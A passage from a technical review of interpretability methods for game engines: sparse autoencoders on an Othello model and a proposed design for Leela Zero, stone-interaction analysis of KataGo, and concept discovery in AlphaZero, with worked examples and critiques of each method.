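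This is a good argument for trying autoencoders on a Go engine, but finding unnamed concepts is harder than the tasks where autoencoders have succeeded. Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher could not have specified it beforehand, though it may be familiar once found. They also define a concept by its description in ordinary language, and researchers usually interpret a feature by having a language model describe what the texts that activate it have in common. For an unnamed Go concept, that step should fail or produce a long, awkward description. Researchers who discard features without a good description would therefore discard the candidates they want.

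### Sorting features with decision trees

To find those candidates, a researcher needs to measure how well existing terms describe each feature. *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026) does this for a model trained on about 5.7 million random games of Othello on a 6 by 6 board. The model predicts legal moves with 99.62 per cent accuracy. Zhang trained sparse autoencoders on the output of each layer, along with transcoders, which are similar but replace one step of the layer's computation instead of reproducing the layer's output.

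Zhang then defined about 700 yes-or-no properties of a position and its history, such as whether an enemy disc is on a certain square or whether a player has already used one. For each feature, Zhang collected equal numbers of positions where it was active and where it was not, and fitted a decision tree to tell them apart. The tree applies up to ten yes-or-no tests in sequence. For one feature, a tree that tested only whether anyone had yet played on square 8 was right every time. Another feature was active mainly near the end of the game, when the board had at least 28 discs and the player had fewer than three legal moves. The tree for that feature had an F1 of 0.959.

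If the tree fails, either the properties are inadequate or they combine in a way that one tree cannot express. Zhang separates these possibilities with a random forest, which pools the predictions of 100 trees, and sorts the features by whether each method reaches an F1 above 0.9:

| Result | Autoencoder features | Transcoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Tree and forest both succeed | 70.3% | 70.9% |
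| Only the forest succeeds | 7.7% | 13.3% |
| Neither succeeds | 20.0% | 13.1% |

In the few remaining cases only the single tree succeeds. The bottom row contains the features that the known properties do not describe. These features become more common in the deeper layers. The share of autoencoder features that a tree describes almost perfectly (F1 above 0.99) falls from 35.8 per cent in the first layer to 6.8 per cent in the last.

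The trees in the top row may be too large to understand, because a tree with ten levels can have 1,024 endpoints. Zhang says that most of the moderately good fits in the last layer come from deep trees that people could not really understand. The cut-off is also somewhat arbitrary. One feature in the bottom row had an F1 of 0.863 with the forest, although a rule that always answers "active" gets 0.67 on balanced examples.

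Zhang's Othello model learned only from random play, so it has no strategy, yet known properties still fail to describe 20 per cent of its features. Zhang thinks that most of the unexplained features in the fifth of its six layers compute which discs a move would flip, which is a rule of the game. A similar share of unexplained features in Leela Zero would therefore not suggest that it has concepts Go players have no words for.

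### A design for Leela Zero

A preliminary literature search found no published study that trains a sparse autoencoder on a full-size Go engine, though one may exist. The design below is therefore a proposal based on the chess and Othello work.

The natural unit is one board point, so every position provides 361 examples of 256 numbers each. An example from halfway up the tower belongs to one point but can reflect much of the board, since information has had 20 blocks to spread. Examples from neighbouring points are very similar, so it would be better to take 30 random points from each of 10 million positions than every point from 830,000. Either choice would give about 300 million examples, the number Karvonen and colleagues used to train an autoencoder in less than a day on one graphics processor. It would make sense to train separate dictionaries after blocks 10, 20 and 30, because a channel's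 meaning can change between layers.

The dictionary should be larger than Poupart's. The engine has to learn each pattern in up to eight orientations, so 2,048 features might represent only 256 ideas. Representing 2,048 ideas in all eight orientations would take 16,384 features. A dictionary of that size on 256 channels needs no more computation than Karvonen and colleagues' larger dictionaries, which had 8,192 features on 512 channels. JumpReLU is probably the best variant because it lets the number of active features vary, and a quiet corner should need fewer than a fight. Zhang found that forcing a fixed number of features to be active added noise in simple positions.

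Some concepts concern the whole board, such as whether to avoid complications when ahead. To look for them, the researcher can pool the activations by taking each channel's average and maximum over all the points, then train a second autoencoder on the resulting 512 numbers. If one set of alternate points in Leela Zero's checkerboards is high when the player to move is ahead, and the other set is high when that player is behind, the average over the board could be the same in both cases. It would be safer to pool the two sets separately, and the edges too, because the engine uses one edge to store information about passing.

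Merging the rotated copies comes next. The researcher runs the engine on a few thousand positions and on all eight versions of each. For every pair of features i and j and every rotation or reflection g, she computes the correlation between

fᵢ(x, p) and fⱼ(gx, gp)

where x is a position and p a point on it. If the correlation is close to 1, feature j does on the turned board what feature i does on the original, and the two belong to one family. The match will sometimes be imperfect, because training may split an idea into two features in one orientation and not in another. A feature with no counterpart in any other orientation could be internal bookkeeping.

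The researcher then fits a small regression tree, with at most four questions in a row, to predict each family's strength from known properties. The list would include:

- atari, liberties, eyes, cuts and ladders, from rules
- estimates of territory and influence, and Wu's fighting liberties if someone can write a rule for them
- the outputs of probes for sente and good shape, poor as they are
- bookkeeping such as the distance to the edge, the move number and the location of the last move

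Each property should be defined relative to the point and the player to move, as in "an enemy chain next to this point is in atari". The fit is the tree's r² on new games.

Poor fit is not enough, because a feature may do nothing. To measure its effect on play, the researcher removes it from the activation at every point,

a′ = a − fᵢdᵢ

and runs the remaining blocks. This leaves everything the dictionary failed to reproduce in place, so its errors do not affect the result. The effect is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and changed policies, averaged over positions where the feature is active so that rare features are not at a disadvantage. The change in the engine's estimate of the winner can serve as a second measure. The whole family should go at once, along with any duplicates, since Zhang's transcoders had 29 extra copies of one feature, and removing one copy might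 change nothing. Other layers can compensate as well. When Zhang switched off features for an enemy disc in the fifth layer, the model began to predict moves that would be legal only without that disc, but the same change one or two layers earlier had almost no effect.

A simple ranking multiplies the effect by the share of variation that the tree leaves unexplained:

| Family | Effect on policy | r² | Effect × (1 − r²) |
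|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.015 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.060 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0095 |

In this invented example, family A has the most effect on the engine, but players already have terms for nearly all of it. Family C is unfamiliar but has little effect. Family B is therefore the one to show to a professional.

The researcher also needs to know how many families would rank this high in a network with nothing new in it. She can repeat the procedure on a network of the same design that learned only to predict human moves. Any high-ranking families there probably reflect properties missing from the list, as Wu's five unexplained channels in his imitation network suggest. If a family in Leela Zero is active at the same points as one of these families, she can rank it lower.

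Even so, the ranking would miss some unnamed concepts. In ordinary positions, the engines' faulty notion of a living group agrees with the human one, so a tree that includes life and death would fit it almost perfectly, and the faulty notion would rank near the bottom, with A. When a family has a large effect and a very good fit, the few positions where the tree is badly wrong are therefore worth checking.

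## Extracting stone patterns from KataGo's value estimate

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, removed stones from a position, recorded how KataGo's estimate of the winner changed, and looked for groups of stones that had an effect as a group. Their candidates were shapes on the board, so they didn't have to look inside the network or interpret directions in its activations, as they would with a sparse autoencoder. They hoped to find shapes that players did not know and teach them to people, which makes this one of the few studies to search a Go engine directly for ideas beyond human knowledge.

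### What a group of stones adds to the score

Zhou and colleagues used only KataGo's value estimate, without the policy or the tree search. They converted p, the estimated probability that White wins, into log-odds, which they call White's advantage score:

v = log(p / (1 − p))

The score is 0 when the game is even and 1.5 when White has about an 82 per cent chance. To measure what a set of stones S contributes as a group, they used a sum that John Harsanyi introduced in a 1963 paper on bargaining:

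I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T)

The sum runs over every subset T of S. The term v(T) is the score when, of the stones under study, only those in T remain, and |S| and |T| are the numbers of stones in each set. For a pair, the formula takes the score with both stones, subtracts the scores with each one alone, and adds the score with neither.

Suppose that A and B are white stones that would like to connect, and that C is a black stone on the point where Black can cut them. The scores here are invented:

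| Stones left on the board | Score v | Interaction I |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | |
| A | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| A and C | −0.1 | 0 |
| B and C | −0.2 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0.4 | −0.6 |

The interaction of A and B is 1.5 − 0.4 − 0.3 + 0 = 0.8. The two stones are worth 0.8 more together than separately, as one would expect if they connect. The interaction of all three stones is 0.4 − (1.5 − 0.1 − 0.2) + (0.4 + 0.3 − 0.5) − 0 = −0.6, so the cut removes most of the connection's value.

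The interactions in the last column add up to 0.4, the score with all three stones present. Interactions computed from any eight scores, even random ones, would add up to the three-stone score, as long as the empty board scores 0. (Otherwise its score has to be added.) So reproducing an engine's judgements with interactions isn't evidence that the engine evaluates positions in terms of shapes, unless a few interactions are enough.

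### Stones that can stand in for each other

An interaction like the one between A and B is an "and" interaction, which takes effect only when every stone in the set is present. This suits some Go ideas badly. Suppose either of two White stones, D and E, would break a Black ladder. The score is 0 with neither stone and 1 with D, E or both. Describing this with "and" interactions takes three terms: 1 for D, 1 for E, and −1 for the pair to avoid counting the benefit twice.

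*Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023) adds a second kind of interaction, an "or", which takes effect when at least one stone in the set is present. Zhou and colleagues compute it from the boards that remain after removing each subset:

I_or(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(N \ T)

N is the full set of stones under study, and N \ T is the set left after removing T. For the two ladder breakers, this gives −(0 − 1 − 1 + 1) = 1 for the pair and 0 for each stone alone, so one term replaces three.

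The same scores now have more than one exact description, so Zhou and colleagues needed a way to choose. They split the score of every board into two parts,

v_and(T) = v(T)/2 + s(T) and v_or(T) = v(T)/2 − s(T)

and let a computer adjust the shifts s(T), one per board, until the absolute sizes of all the interactions add up to as little as possible. With the ladder breakers, it would prefer the "or" description, with a total of 1, to the "and" description, with a total of 3. A sparse autoencoder's penalty favours short descriptions in much the same way.

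The fit may also change each board's score by up to 0.38 to allow for noise in KataGo's output. A change of 0.38 is enough to raise White's chance of winning from 50 to 59 per cent.

### Ten stones at a time

Zhou and colleagues generated each board by having KataGo play both sides, then chose five white and five black stones and kept the others as a fixed background. Ten stones have 1,024 subsets, so KataGo evaluated 1,024 versions of each board. Excluding the empty set, there are 1,023 possible "and" interactions and 1,023 possible "or" interactions.

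An interaction counted as salient if it was more than 15 per cent as strong as the strongest one. On the first boards examined, 80 to 85 per cent of interactions had negligible effects, leaving roughly 300 to 400 that mattered. After a correction for lopsided boards, more than 90 per cent of interactions across 50 boards had small effects, and explaining one board usually took about 100 to 250 interactions.

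Zhou and colleagues had some reason to expect only a few interactions. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) argues that well-trained networks usually encode only a small number of them. But the proof assumes, among other conditions, that the network's output falls as more of the input is hidden. In Go, hiding black stones usually raises White's score. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to establish whether a value network meets the conditions, and they were right to measure the interactions instead of relying on the proof.

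The measurement is less impressive than it looks, though. If independent random numbers replaced KataGo's 1,024 scores, about 70 per cent of the "and" interactions would still fall below the threshold before any fitting, by a rough calculation. This is because the sums for large sets have many more terms, so a few of them are very large and raise the threshold for the rest. The fit would then make the random scores look even sparser. Running the whole procedure on shuffled scores would show how much of the 90 per cent comes from KataGo, but Zhou and colleagues do not report such a control.

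They report that the interactions closely reproduce KataGo's scores on all the altered boards. But their formula for this check adds up every interaction, which guarantees a close match apart from the noise allowance. Adding up only the salient interactions would have been a real test.

### Why most of the patterns were large

At first, most of the salient interactions involved many of the ten stones. This was a problem for teaching, because a pattern of eight particular stones may never occur again. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, three patterns of three stones carry over from one board to another, but a pattern of eight does not.

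They attribute this to positions where one side has far fewer stones than the other. KataGo learned to evaluate positions from self-play games, in which the two sides usually have similar numbers of stones. After a researcher removes several stones of one colour, KataGo's estimate already shows the game as nearly decided, so removing another stone hardly changes it.

An invented example shows how this creates false patterns. Suppose the score depends only on the number of extra white stones, and is 0 with none, 3 with one, 4 with two and 4 with three. The interaction of all three stones is then 4 − 3×4 + 3×3 − 0 = 1, even though the stones' arrangement has no effect on the score.

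The correction subtracts an amount a_k from each board's score. This amount depends only on k, the number of white stones left from the chosen ten minus the number of black ones. Each a_k starts as the average score of all boards with that k, and the computer then adjusts it along with the shifts. In the example, subtracting 0, 3, 4 and 4 gives every board a score of 0, which removes the false pattern.

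Zhou and colleagues' mathematical argument for this explanation contains a mistake. They approximate the flattening curve with a quadratic and claim that its squared terms do not cancel in the sum, but these terms do cancel for three or more stones. With three stones, for example, 9 − 3×4 + 3×1 − 0 = 0. The explanation may well be right anyway, because a curve that flattens abruptly, like the one in the example, still produces false patterns.

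Noise probably contributes too. Zhou and colleagues show that if the errors in the scores are independent, their variances add up in an interaction. The sum for ten stones has 1,024 terms, so its typical error would be 32 times that of a single score. Their settings suggest that the problem was serious. They set the allowance of 0.38 at 1 per cent of the average strength of the strongest interactions before the fit, so that average must have been about 38. An effect of 38 in log-odds would mean near certainty to 16 decimal places, which is not believable for a shape on a Go board.

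The corrected method found much weaker interactions among large sets of stones. Zhou and colleagues also describe an extra penalty on interactions of six or more stones, but don't say whether they used it in this comparison. If they did, some of the improvement came from the penalty.

### From interactions to coalitions

Even 100 interactions are too many to teach for one position, so Zhou and colleagues looked for groups of stones that recur across them, which they call coalitions. If stones 1, 3, 4, 5 and 8 form one interaction, stones 1, 3 and 8 another, and stones 1, 3, 8 and 9 a third, then stones 1, 3 and 8 are a coalition common to all three.

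To judge which side a coalition favours, they needed to combine the interactions it belongs to. Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2023), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, supplied the formula:

φ(T) = Σ (|T| / |S|) × [I_and(S) + I_or(S)]

The sum covers every set S that contains the coalition T, and T receives a share of each set's interaction equal to its share of the stones in S. A positive result favours White. In the cut example, A and B receive all of their own interaction and two-thirds of the one that includes C, for a total of 0.8 + (2/3)(−0.6) = 0.4.

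For a single stone, the formula gives the Shapley value, a standard way to divide a total among contributors. It is 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B. These add up to 1.1, but the pair's attribution is only 0.4 because it leaves out the effect each stone has without the other. Zheng and colleagues prove that such differences always come from interactions that contain some but not all of the coalition's stones.

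### What the professionals thought

With guidance from professional players, Zhou and colleagues annotated 50 coalitions by hand. They published 16 of these, from four boards, with further examples in an appendix. The players then compared the attributions with their own understanding.

On one board, a coalition had a higher attribution with white stone 5 than with white stone 2 in its place. The players agreed. Stone 5 protected four other white stones, while stone 2 did much less than its neighbours. On another board, adding white stone 2 to a group of three lowered the attribution, and the players agreed that the stone was a wasted move because the group was already there.

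The same board also had a result that confused them. The coalition of stones 6, 7 and 8 had an attribution of 1.00, which favours White, but stones 3, 6 and 7 had −1.15, which favours Black. On a board in the appendix, the attributions implied that a black stone was a low-value move, although the players considered it valuable.

Zhou and colleagues say that many cases matched human understanding and a few conflicted with it, but they give no totals. They discuss nine coalitions that matched, on three boards, and ten that conflicted, on six boards. Because they chose which cases to discuss, these counts don't show how often coalitions match or conflict with human understanding overall.

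The players also co-wrote the study, and they knew KataGo's evaluation when they explained it. They might have found equally good reasons for the opposite result. Mixing in some attributions with the sign reversed would have shown whether the players could tell them from the real ones.

Several of the verdicts also depend on a doubtful inference. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a stone is a low-value move when adding it to a coalition lowers that side's attribution. In the example of the cut, the attribution is 0.6 for A alone and 0.4 for A and B together, so by that reasoning B would be a bad stone for White. Yet adding B raises White's score whichever of the other stones are present: from 0 to 0.3, from 0.4 to 1.5, from −0.5 to −0.2 and from −0.1 to 0.4. The attribution falls because the larger coalition's attribution excludes what A does alone. The black stone in the appendix could be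 a case of this with the colours reversed, in which case KataGo and the professionals may not have disagreed.

The way they chose the coalitions also made a discovery less likely, because people deciding which stones to score tend to choose groups they already recognize as shapes.

### Boards that never occur in play

Taking stones off a legal position always leaves another legal position, because it can only add liberties, but most of these positions would hardly ever arise in a real game. If the ten stones include one from a wall that settled a fight 50 moves ago, removing it leaves a hole that the opponent would have used long before. KataGo then has to evaluate a position unlike those it trained on, and its estimate may depend largely on whose turn it is to play in the hole.

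Of the 1,024 versions of the board, 252 have lost equal numbers of white and black stones, and 420 have lost one more of one colour than the other. In the remaining 352, about a third of the total, the difference is at least two stones. A two-stone head start gave Shin Jinseo an estimated 99 per cent chance of beating KataGo. The correction removes the average effect of such an imbalance, but the individual boards remain just as strange.

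One remedy would be to move a stone to a point where it has little effect, instead of removing it. This keeps the number of stones the same, but the new point has to be chosen carefully, and the stone's original point is still left empty.

Zhou and colleagues studied only ten stones because each extra stone doubles the number of boards to evaluate. Twenty stones would need over a million evaluations, and 100 stones about 1.3 × 10³⁰. But the choice of stones affects the result. When C is one of the stones under study, the interaction of A and B is 0.8, because the formula measures it with C off the board. If C is part of the fixed background instead, the same interaction is 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.2. A strong shape can therefore become a weak one on the same board without any change in KataGo's value estimates.

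A coalition is also only a set of particular stones on a particular board. To count as a concept in the sense used here, it would have to help on other boards too. Zhou and colleagues did not test systematically whether the same shape had a similar attribution elsewhere. Press and Golubev use a test on new positions for chess, which would also suit coalitions.

### Later work and the cases that conflicted

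Zheng and colleagues studied KataGo again in the version of their paper published at a machine-learning conference in 2025. Professionals again chose ten stones, from a board after 40 moves of self-play. This time, the researchers considered the strongest interactions as candidates as well as the shapes players had marked, which made them more likely to notice an unfamiliar shape.

They also hired five expert players to look at many more boards. On the players' advice, they excluded coalitions of more than six stones as probable noise. Some of the remaining coalitions did not fit the players' intuition. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people judge a shape by reading a few moves ahead, whereas the network has learned long-term regularities from far more games. The players said they had learned something from the patterns, but Zheng and colleagues do not report how many coalitions conflicted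 with the players' intuition or test whether anyone played better afterwards.

In the same paper, Zheng and colleagues describe a useful check for sentences, images and artificial functions, but not for Go. It measures the share of the interaction strength involving a coalition's stones that comes from sets containing the whole coalition. The result is close to 1 for a group that the network always treats as a unit and close to 0 for one that no interaction contains in full. An arbitrary group can score in between. In a language model, the pair "mesmerizing performances" scored 0.743, and a pair of words that split the name "Blair Witch" still scored 0.425. In the example of the cut, A and B score 1.2/1.9, or about 0.63. A low score for a puzzling Go coalition would suggest that KataGo does not treat those stones as a unit, and that a player has nothing to learn from the coalition.

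When a coalition passes that check and professionals still disagree with it, KataGo may be wrong. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, a post about training KataGo on a famously difficult problem, names blind spots for unusual shapes as a weakness of modern engines. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) gives an example from another AlphaZero-type network, which badly misjudged positions involving *ishinoshita*, in which a player lets the opponent capture several stones and then captures in return, possibly because the pattern was too rare in training. KataGo's trouble with rings could even look like a discovery. If its evaluation jumps when one stone closes a small ring, the ring's stones will have a strong "and" interaction that professionals will rightly find baffling.

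Comparing engines would catch some of these errors. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) refines the method so that the interactions are sparser and different networks share more of them, though its experiments do not involve Go. Nobody seems to have compared the interactions extracted from two Go engines, and no one outside the group appears to have repeated the KataGo study.

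*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* compares KataGo's map of territory with Leela Zero's on 50 positions from AlphaGo's games against professionals. The maps broadly agreed, but the engines sometimes assigned the same boundary stones to opposite sides. Zhou and colleagues' coalitions are small local groups like these, so broad agreement across the whole board would not be enough to confirm a coalition.

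## Finding concepts by comparing chosen and rejected lines of play

Zhou and colleagues had to invent boards by removing stones, and many of those boards would never occur in a game. An engine's tree search produces more natural boards. It explores several lines of play and chooses one. Something that appears in the chosen line but not in the others may be the reason for the choice.

Schut and colleagues turned this idea into a method and used it to look for new chess concepts in AlphaZero. Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) call the result a proof of concept in the journal version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, because four grandmasters solved more of the engine's puzzles after studying its solutions to others. Schut's doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (2025), gives further details.

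The method looks for the ideas behind plans, which may only become apparent over several moves. Schut and colleagues compare this to driving. A single moment can show that a car is on the motorway, but it takes several to show that it is accelerating.

### Positions where more training changed the move

On the same hardware, AlphaZero always plays the same game from the same starting position. Schut and colleagues therefore started 1,308 games from a wide range of standard openings. They took two versions of the network from late in training, 75 Elo points apart, and looked for positions where the two policies preferred different moves. Schut adds that the disagreement also had to affect the stronger version's evaluation. This left 3,974 positions, about three per game. (By the usual Elo formula, the stronger version would score about 61 per cent against the weaker one, although the preprint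 says 68.)

If an idea decides one of these positions, the network probably learned it late in training, when it already played better than any person. That makes the idea only somewhat more likely to be new to people. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned ladders late, although they are a basic idea for human players. The stronger version may also just be better at weighing ideas that both versions have.

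Schut and colleagues ran the tree search from each position and took the first five or ten moves of the line it preferred. They then collected rejected lines, which the search had valued at least 0.2 lower or visited clearly less often. Values run from −1 to +1, so ignoring draws, a difference of 0.2 is ten percentage points in the chance of winning. They required this gap to exclude cases where the search chose more or less at random between equally good lines. For ten-move lines, they also used rejected lines that branched off after the first move.

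The network's perspective switches with each move, so Schut and colleagues used every second position in a line to find one player's plan. They used every position to find concepts that matter to both players.

### The sparsest vector that separates the lines

For each starting position, a computer then looks for a vector v that gives the chosen line a higher score than the rejected lines:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ,ⱼ for every depth t and every rejected line j

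Here z⁺ₜ is the network's activation after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ,ⱼ is the activation at the same depth in rejected line j. The norm ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights in v. Keeping it small pushes most weights to zero, which is how Schut and colleagues try to keep irrelevant information out of the concept. If the chosen plan works by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, they reverse the inequality.

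Suppose a layer has only two numbers, and there is one rejected line:

| | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After move 1 | (4, 1) | (1, 2) | (3, −1) |
| After move 2 | (5, 3) | (3, 2) | (2, 1) |

The first number is enough to separate the lines. The vector (0.5, 0) gives the chosen line scores of 2 and 2.5, and the rejected line scores of 0.5 and 1.5. The second number cannot separate them by itself, because after move 1 it is higher in the rejected line.

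But the vector (0, 0) also satisfies the inequality as printed, because it scores every position 0. Its weights have the smallest possible sum, so the computer should always return it. Replacing "at least as high" with "higher" would not help, because halving the weights of any solution gives another solution with a smaller sum, so no solution would have the smallest sum.

The usual remedy is to require the chosen line to score at least 1 more than the rejected line. With this margin, (0, 0) fails and (0.5, 0) becomes the best answer, with a sum of 0.5. The vector (0.4, 0.2) also meets both conditions, but its sum is 0.6. The choice of 1 is arbitrary, since a margin of 2 would just double the weights.

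The preprint's appendix and Schut's thesis both repeat the inequality for each set of data, but neither gives a margin or a rule that fixes the length of v. The researchers must have used something of the kind, because a zero vector would pass every comparison in the tests described below, and many of their vectors failed some. A margin would also need an exception for positions that both lines share. If a rejected line branches off at the third move, its first two positions are the same as the chosen line's, so any vector gives them equal scores.

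A more serious problem is that the vector has far more weights than it needs. Schut and colleagues searched mainly in layer 19, the last block of AlphaZero's tower, where the activation has 256 numbers for each of 64 squares, or 16,384 in all. Suppose one rejected line branches off at each of the first five moves of a ten-move line. That gives 10 + 9 + 8 + 7 + 6 = 40 comparisons between positions that differ. A vector with 16,384 weights can almost always satisfy 40 comparisons with at most 40 non-zero weights, even if the activations are random numbers.

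Finding a vector is therefore no evidence of a concept. Schut and colleagues accept that many of their vectors represent known ideas or apply to only one position, and rely on later filters to remove them. Many vectors also duplicate each other. When the researchers compared 1,371 vectors for known and new concepts, they dropped 580 that had correlations above 0.99 with others.

### Trying the method on known concepts

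Before looking for new concepts, Schut and colleagues checked that the method could find labeled ones. For concepts that a single position can show, they compared positions with and without the concept instead of lines of play. They fitted a vector to some of the pairs and counted how often it ranked the position with the concept higher in pairs not used for fitting. Guessing would be right about half the time.

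The vectors detected the presence of a piece, such as a queen, correctly 99 per cent of the time at layer 19. This is a very easy test, because each pair was a position with the piece and the same position without it, and the input marks every piece. Ten examples were often enough.

The parts of Stockfish's evaluation formula averaged 76 per cent at layer 19, but individual results varied widely. Mobility for White scored 1.0, while the difference in material scored between 0.6 and 0.8. White's king safety scored 1.0 when calculated for the middlegame and 0.0 when adjusted for the stage of the game. A vector that had learned nothing would score about 0.5, so the 0.0 probably indicates a fault in the labels or the test.

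In the most relevant test, Schut and colleagues used lines of play from a collection of chess puzzles grouped by strategic theme, with 100 positions per theme. For each of 14 themes, they fitted a vector to the chosen and rejected lines from some of the puzzles. The vectors then separated chosen from rejected lines in the remaining puzzles 92 per cent of the time.

The vectors may capture something much less specific than the themes. The search rejected those lines because it rated them as worse, so any direction that tracks who is winning would tend to separate chosen lines from rejected ones, whatever the theme. One could check this by trying the vector for knight outposts on puzzles about open files, where it should do much worse if it is specific to outposts. Schut and colleagues do not report such a test. The same doubt applies to vectors fitted without labels.

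### Amplifying a concept

A vector may describe something the network stores but never uses. To test this, Schut and colleagues pushed the activation z towards the concept and recorded whether the policy chose different moves:

z̃ = (1 − α)z + αβ(‖z‖/‖v‖)v

The double bars without a subscript stand for ordinary length. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the original activation to remove, and β sets how much of the concept to add in its place. Dividing v by its length means only its direction matters.

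Take z = (3, 4), which has length 5, and v = (0.5, 0) from the example above. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.01, the value that worked best, the original activation shrinks to (1.5, 2). The added part is 0.5 × 0.01 × (5/0.5) × (0.5, 0) = (0.025, 0), so the result is (1.525, 2).

Schut and colleagues used the strategic puzzles again to test the effect of amplifying a theme's vector. They counted how often the policy's top move, without any search, was a correct solution, and reported the change relative to the count without amplification. Amplifying a theme's vector could help AlphaZero solve more of that theme's puzzles. The vectors that had separated unseen lines most accurately helped most.

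In the example, though, the main change is to the activation's length, which is halved, while the added part is only 1 per cent as long as what remains. Shrinking an activation can by itself change the preferred move, because the later layers add constants that do not shrink with it. Setting β to 0, or using a random vector, would show how much of the improvement comes from the shrinking. The link with accuracy is some evidence that the vectors contributed, since the shrinking is the same for every vector.

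Adding the concept more strongly lowered the scores. Schut gives scores from the runs used to choose β, which covered two themes. In the first layer of the policy head, the score fell from 59.4 with β at 0.01 to 40.3 with β at 2. In layer 19, it fell from 60.4 to 55.8. A large β may put the network in a state that never occurs in play. Still, the test supports only a small effect, and Schut and colleagues report results for the named themes, not for the new concepts.

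### Teaching a weaker network

Schut and colleagues first filtered the unlabelled vectors by whether they could be taught. The teacher was the finished AlphaZero network, and the student was an earlier version of it.

The lessons were prototypes, positions in which the chosen line scores higher on the concept vector than a rejected one at every depth. Schut and colleagues looked for them among 30,000 positions from AlphaZero's games. Some positions would qualify even with a meaningless vector. If it had an even chance of scoring the chosen line higher at each of five depths, independently, about 940 positions (one in 32) would qualify. With ten depths, about 29 would. The number would probably be higher in practice, because successive positions in a line are similar, so a vector that scores the chosen line higher at one depth is likely to do so at the next.

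The student learned to reproduce the teacher's move probabilities on some of the prototypes. Schut and colleagues then measured how often its top move matched the teacher's on the rest. For comparison, they trained another student the same way on random positions from AlphaZero's games. An appendix to the preprint describes a good way to choose these positions, which is to draw a random vector and use its prototypes.

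In the examples they plot, students taught with a concept's prototypes did clearly better on new prototypes than students taught with random positions. But they also did better on random positions. The prototypes were apparently better lessons in general, perhaps because the best move in them is clearer or more important. An invented example shows how to separate the two effects:

| Share of top moves matching the teacher's | New prototypes | Random positions |
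|---|---|---|
| Student taught with prototypes | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Student taught with random positions | 0.40 | 0.35 |

The prototypes raise the score by 0.20 on new prototypes and by 0.10 on random positions, so only 0.10 of the gain is specific to the concept. Schut and colleagues make this kind of double comparison when they test whether two concepts are related, but they do not report it as a condition for passing the filter.

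The filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. Schut and colleagues attribute this to the rule for choosing the student, so the figure may not mean that the test of learning was demanding. The student had to be the latest saved version whose top move matched the teacher's on less than 20 per cent of the prototypes. A candidate seems to have failed if no suitable version disagreed with the teacher this often. Schut and colleagues don't say how much more a student had to learn from prototypes than from random positions.

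The rule may also select students that are too weak. The students appear to have started at roughly AlphaZero's level after 16,000 training steps, which the plots mark. Kramnik judged that AlphaZero did not yet handle material reliably at that stage. Such a student could get better at a concept's prototypes by learning not to lose pieces. A version from late in training would be a better student for finding advanced ideas, because it would have little else left to learn.

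### Whether AlphaZero's games contain something extra

A concept that a network can learn may be one that every grandmaster already knows. To look for signs of new ideas, Schut and colleagues collected 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. They ran AlphaZero's network on both sets and put each set of activations in a table, with one row for each position and one column for each number in the layer.

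Schut and colleagues then calculated the rank of each table, which is the smallest number of rows from which all the others can be built by scaling and adding. A table with the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) has rank 2, because the third row is the sum of the other two. They treat rank informally as a proxy for the number of concepts.

| | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Largest possible rank |
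|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| First layer of the policy head | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games have a rank about 5 per cent higher than human games at layer 19. Schut and colleagues argue that more varied positions cannot explain this difference, because the human positions varied slightly more in the input, with a rank of 730 against 728.

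That reply is weaker than it looks, because the rank of the input does not measure how pieces combine. Suppose the input has two numbers, each showing whether a certain piece is present, and the network adds a third that is 1 only when both pieces are present. One set of games contains the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the other also contains (1, 1). Both sets of inputs have rank 2. The activations for the first set, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), also have rank 2, but the second set adds (1, 1, 1), which raises the rank to 3. The same network processed both sets, so the extra direction comes from a combination that occurred in only one of them and not from any new learning.

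The input ranks may also be close to a practical ceiling. Six kinds of piece in two colours on 64 squares give 768 possibilities, or 736 without the squares where pawns cannot stand, and both input ranks are just below 736. The full input also contains earlier positions, so its rank could in principle be much higher. But if those positions added little, both sets contained nearly every piece on nearly every square, and their input ranks could hardly have differed.

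The result also depends on how the researchers drew the samples. Ten positions from one game have more in common than ten from different games, so the number of games affects the rank. The mix of openings and endgames also affects it, and Schut mentions that AlphaZero's games are longer. Matching the samples on these factors and repeating the calculation with fresh samples would show whether a gap of 412 is unusual.

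Computing a rank also requires a cut-off. Rounding errors give almost every table at least a little strength in every direction, so software ignores directions below a certain strength. If a table's directions have strengths of 5, 0.1 and 0.001, its rank is 3, 2 or 1 depending on the cut-off. Schut and colleagues do not state theirs. A plot of the rank at many cut-offs would show whether AlphaZero's games have more strong directions or only more weak ones.

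### The novelty filter

The second filter compares individual vectors with the two sets of games. It starts with a singular value decomposition of each table, Z = UΣVᵀ. This finds the directions along which the activations are largest, in order of strength. The filter then asks how well the k strongest directions from each set can rebuild the concept vector v:

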